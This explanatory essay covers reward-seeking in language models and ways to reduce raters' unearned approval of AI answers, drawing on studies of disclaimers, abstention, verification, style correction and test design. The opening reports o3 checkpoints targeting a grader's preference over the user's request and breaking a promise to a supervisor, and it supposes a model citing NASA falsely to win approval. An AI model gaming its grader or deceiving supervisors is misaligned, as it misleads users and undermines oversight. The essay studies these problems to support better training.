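So far, optimization has meant that training makes highly rated kinds of text more common. A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one example, a version of OpenAI's o3 received a request for a random odd number, along with a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4.

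Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader when the users and the grader prefer the same thing, so the researchers made those preferences conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that preferred one coding style and users or developers who preferred another, and a second copy on documents that reversed the preferences. They used documents because a model might treat such a claim in a prompt as false or as a test. If both copies followed the grader's supposed preference, serving the user could not explain the difference between them. Later versions of o3 tended to follow the grader's supposed preference more than earlier ones did.

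The same method changed how honest the models were. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

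The graders in these documents were automated, and the study did not test authority cues or beliefs about human raters. But if a model learned from similar documents that raters seldom check citations, it could add citations wherever it predicted that raters wouldn't check them. Even if it had learned that Saturn has more moons than Jupiter, it might still answer "Jupiter" and falsely cite NASA, because it predicted that the rater would believe it.

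## Reducing unearned approval in a rating task

A rating team can try to reduce false approvals without first working out how many come from default trust and how many from authority cues. But it has to track how often raters reject right answers, because a measure that only makes raters stricter will increase those rejections too.

### Saying "I don't know" and paying for accuracy

The simplest change is to add a "cannot tell" button, so that unsure raters don't have to guess. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) suggests that few raters would press it. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash.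 The researchers had picked questions that this model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was not a sensible way to save effort.

In the first experiment, people without AI advice declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. About a tenth of the requests to the model had failed, so the researchers ran the experiment again with wrong answers recorded in advance. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without AI advice and 3% with it.

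The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table compares people with and without AI advice. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Experiment | Money at stake? | "I don't know", without and with AI | Right, without and with AI | Wrong, without and with AI |
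|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, stakes explained once (812 people) | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% | 55%, 89% |
| | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% | 46%, 81% |
| Advice on request, stakes repeated at every question (843 people) | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% | 40%, 87% |
| | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% | 32%, 76% |
| Advice always on screen, stakes repeated at every question (853 people) | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% | 38%, 92% |
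| | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% | 34%, 79% |

People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. They were also far more confident. In the first of the three experiments, when nothing was at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 0–100 scale.

Money made people ask for advice less often, and it reduced wrong answers by 8 to 13 percentage points among those with AI advice. When the researchers repeated the payment rule at every question, people with AI advice declined a little more often (8% instead of 2%, and 7% instead of 1%). But they still declined far less often than people without AI, and at least three quarters of their answers were wrong.

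The payment rule may be part of the reason. If the reward for a right answer equals the penalty for a wrong one, people should answer whenever they think they are more than 50% likely to be right. In general, the threshold is the penalty divided by the sum of the penalty and the reward. People with AI advice and money at stake were 74% confident on average. If that figure can be treated as a probability, the penalty would have to be almost three times the reward before the average participant did better by declining. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test larger penalties, which may lead raters to choose "cannot tell" whenever a question seems to require effort.

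None of the five experiments included advice from a person, so any ready answer may have the same effect, whoever supplies it. This matters little in practice for a rating team, because raters always have an answer in front of them, as participants did in the last experiment. It matters more that participants had to produce an answer themselves, whereas raters judge one.

A team can pay raters for accuracy only on answers it already knows to be right or wrong. A "cannot tell" option leaves the team with fewer verdicts, mostly on the hardest questions, unless someone with more time judges those questions.

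### Warnings about mistakes

A disclaimer is easy to add, but it may not offset the effect of an authoritative tone. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues in which an authoritative conversational style increased people's trust, and warning them beforehand about possible inaccuracies did not reduce it.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had more success with one of the two tasks in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in two photographed jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and could change their answer. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information. For another group, the researchers highlighted words for which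 the model's uncertainty was high, and a third group got an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own. The d′ values, which measure how well people told right advice from wrong, are calculated from these rates.

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
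|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

The disclaimer seems to have made people more discerning, while the highlighting mostly made them follow less advice, whether right or wrong. Relying on the exact figures would be a mistake, though.

Each rate is based on roughly 90 decisions about two questions, so the 12-point fall in following wrong advice is uncertain by about 15 points either way. On the bean jars, the disclaimer did not clearly help people tell good advice from bad.

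Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times. A rater might see it hundreds of times a week and stop noticing it, a risk that Bo and colleagues raise. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review this research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. In one experiment they cover, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, countermeasures made people more skeptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the particular false claims they read. A disclaimer can even backfire. Some of the 52 people Todkar (2026) surveyed for *The Transparency Trap* took it as a sign of the AI's honesty.

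Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people got better at catching errors in three kinds of task after reading where the AI tended to fail. A rating team could tell raters that the model often credits scientific agencies with claims they never made, if the team's own tests show this. Such a warning could also improve pairwise comparisons, because raters would give less credit for citing an agency, which only one of the two answers may do, whereas a general warning that lowers trust in both answers equally would not help. The drawback is that someone has to find out how each new version of the model fails and rewrite the warning.

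### A model that sometimes declines to answer

Developers can also train a model to withhold an answer when it is likely to be wrong. Raters then see fewer wrong answers, but they may treat the remaining ones differently.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. Some received advice from the AI every time. Others were told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it stayed silent on two decisions that the researchers chose at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

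The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. The 115 participants who rated themselves highest accepted 53.3% of the final advice if the AI had sometimes been silent and 38.2% if it had not. The others accepted slightly less if the AI had sometimes been silent (68.1% against 73.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant. People's actual accuracy did not predict their response. Those who rated themselves highest found the sometimes silent AI less tiring to deal with, but they showed no sign of greater confidence in it.

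All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the results don't show how silences affect approval of wrong answers. But the silences were random, so they gave no information about the quality of the other advice, and self-rated experts still accepted more of it. They might also accept more wrong answers. If their false approval rate rose in the same proportion, from 38.2% to 53.3%, the model would have to withhold more than 28% of its wrong answers to reduce the number of false approvals.

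The team also has to decide how raters should judge "I don't know". If raters prefer a confident guess such as "Jupiter", training will again teach the model to guess. The team could instruct raters to rank "I don't know" below a right answer and above a wrong one, but raters can follow this rule only if they can tell which answers are wrong.

### Several answers to the same question

A single answer doesn't show that the model might have given a different one on another try. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested whether people would trust GPT-4 less if they saw ten of its answers to a question at once. The study had only 19 participants and found no statistically significant effects, so the interviews are its main result. Some participants compared the answers and took agreement as a sign of accuracy. One thought the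 variety showed how knowledgeable the model was.

Agreement among answers can also mislead raters. One question asked which of three women has an elder brother. The three included Keira, the oldest child in her family, and Clarissa, the youngest in hers, both of whom have brothers. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten displayed answers began by naming Keira. A rater who went with the majority would have approved the wrong answer, perhaps with more confidence than if they had seen it only once.

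Reading ten answers also takes time. Swoopes and colleagues allowed up to two minutes for a single answer and up to four for ten. It is probably better to have a program compare the answers and send raters only the questions where the answers differ, with an instruction to look these questions up.

### Checking before giving a verdict

People tend to check less when an AI has already answered. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less often and did worse. A team can counter this by making the check part of the task, for instance by requiring raters to provide a link and a supporting sentence from a source before they can enter a verdict. In the earlier example with invented rates, a citation lowered approval of wrong answers only if more than about 23% of raters opened it. Requiring the check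 could push the share who open it well above that.

Checking is slow, and raters who do it still make mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to research online whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The raters averaged about 25 sentences an hour, and their verdicts matched those of high-quality raters 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority vote of several raters on each sentence raised this to 80.6%.

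An AI that searched the web did better, with 87.7% accuracy. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences where no more than 62% of the runs agreed, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Having people judge only these sentences and the AI judge the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. A team that does this needs far less human checking but accepts the AI's errors wherever the AI is confident.

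Jain and colleagues then gave raters help from the same AI. Raters relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and quoted evidence. With this more limited help on the 280 difficult sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, and by then the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

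Explanations caused a similar problem in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 320 people saw GPT-4o's predictions of whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Adding a written explanation made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and did not make their decisions more accurate.

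One way to reduce unearned approval is to split the rating into two steps. Raters would first see only the bare claim, "Jupiter has the most moons", check it and record a verdict. They would then read the full answer and rate its clarity and usefulness. If the answer appeals to NASA's authority, that can't influence a verdict the rater has already recorded. But this method takes more time, and it withholds explanations that sometimes help raters judge a claim. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, conversation with an AI helped students tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Hiding the explanation makes the most sense for claims that raters can look up, and the least for proofs and other reasoning.

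### Raters who know the subject

Expert raters should rely less on tone and citations because they can judge more of the content themselves. They cost more, so a team might reserve them for questions that other raters mark "cannot tell" or for which the model gives different answers.

But people who resist AI advice don't necessarily spot its errors. The professionals in Logg and colleagues' study made little use of an algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate. In the finance experiment, self-rated experts rejected most of the advice from the AI that always gave it, although all of it was sound. Raters with these habits would have a low false approval rate but would also reject many right answers. It is therefore safer to select raters by how well they tell right answers from wrong ones in a test on the subject than by their credentials or self-rated expertise.

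### Taking style out of the votes

A team can also leave the task unchanged and correct the data afterwards. Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard does this by adding the length and formatting of answers to the Bradley–Terry model and ranking the systems by their scores with those effects removed.

Suppose system A beats system B 57% of the time, and A's answers have a one-unit advantage in irrelevant citations. Given Miroyan and colleagues' coefficient of 0.27, removing this advantage would lower A's win rate to just over 50%.

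The same idea works in training. The developer trains the reward model on the ratings with each answer's length, tone and number of citations as separate inputs. When the model scores new answers, the developer holds these inputs constant, so an extra citation doesn't raise the score by itself.

Subtracting the cue's value works better when trust made the cue stronger than when trust made raters check less. In the illustrative comparison between a plain "Saturn" and a wrong "Jupiter" that cites NASA, the subtraction lowers the wrong answer's win rate from 60% to 27% if trust strengthened the cue, but only from 52% to 38% if trust halved the amount of checking. This is because the correction removes credit for style but doesn't catch errors that raters missed by not checking.

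The correction can also remove approval that an answer earned, because the coefficient for citations may include some of the credit for careful answers. To avoid this, the team can add a citation to randomly chosen copies of the same answer and measure how much the ratings change. Tone is harder to correct for than length, because a program can count words but people disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. If citations no longer raise its ratings, the language model may learn to sound certain instead, so the team should measure several cues before and after the correction.

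### Testing one measure at a time

Most of this evidence comes from people who were answering questions or making decisions, not rating answers for training. A team that wants to know whether a measure, such as requiring a source, reduces false approvals in its own task has to test it there.

1. The team collects about 100 questions whose answers it can establish beyond doubt, and takes one right and one wrong answer to each from the model's own output. Two people check the answer key independently, because an error in it would count good verdicts as bad.
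2. It mixes these answers into the ordinary work, where raters can't recognize them. Each rater judges 20 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones, and never sees two answers to the same question.
3. It randomly assigns half of the raters to the usual task and half to the same task with a required source. Everything else stays the same. It assigns whole raters rather than single ratings, because someone who has got used to looking things up may keep doing so when it is optional.
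4. It doesn't reveal any correct answers until the test is over, since feedback also changes how far people trust an AI.
5. It compares the two groups' false approval rates, along with their approval of right answers, their use of "cannot tell" and the time they took.

The number of ratings depends on the size of the effect the team wants to detect. For false approval rates p₁ and p₂, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires this many ratings of wrong answers in each group:

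n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 45% to 35% requires 7.84 × 0.475 / 0.01, or about 373, ratings per group. With 100 per group, the chance of detecting it would be about 30%, so a useful measure could easily appear ineffective in a small pilot.

The formula assumes that every rating is independent, which would take 373 raters per group, each judging one answer. Ratings by the same person tend to be similar because some people are more lenient than others. If each rater judges m wrong answers and the correlation between two ratings by the same rater is ρ, the team has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 wrong answers per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and each group needs 728 ratings from 37 raters. With 100 wrong answers per rater, each group needs about 2,220 ratings and still needs 23 raters. Recruiting more people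 is therefore usually cheaper than giving the same people more to judge.

With 37 raters per group and as many right answers as wrong ones, the whole test takes 2,960 ratings. That is about 117 hours of work at the pace of the raters in Jain and colleagues' study.

Suppose the false approval rate falls from 45% to 35%. If approval of right answers stays at 80%, d′ has risen from 0.97 to 1.23, and raters have become better at telling right from wrong. If approval of right answers has dropped to 72%, d′ has not changed and raters are only stricter. The team should also repeat the test after a few weeks of ordinary work, because by then raters may have grown used to a warning or found the quickest way to meet the source requirement.
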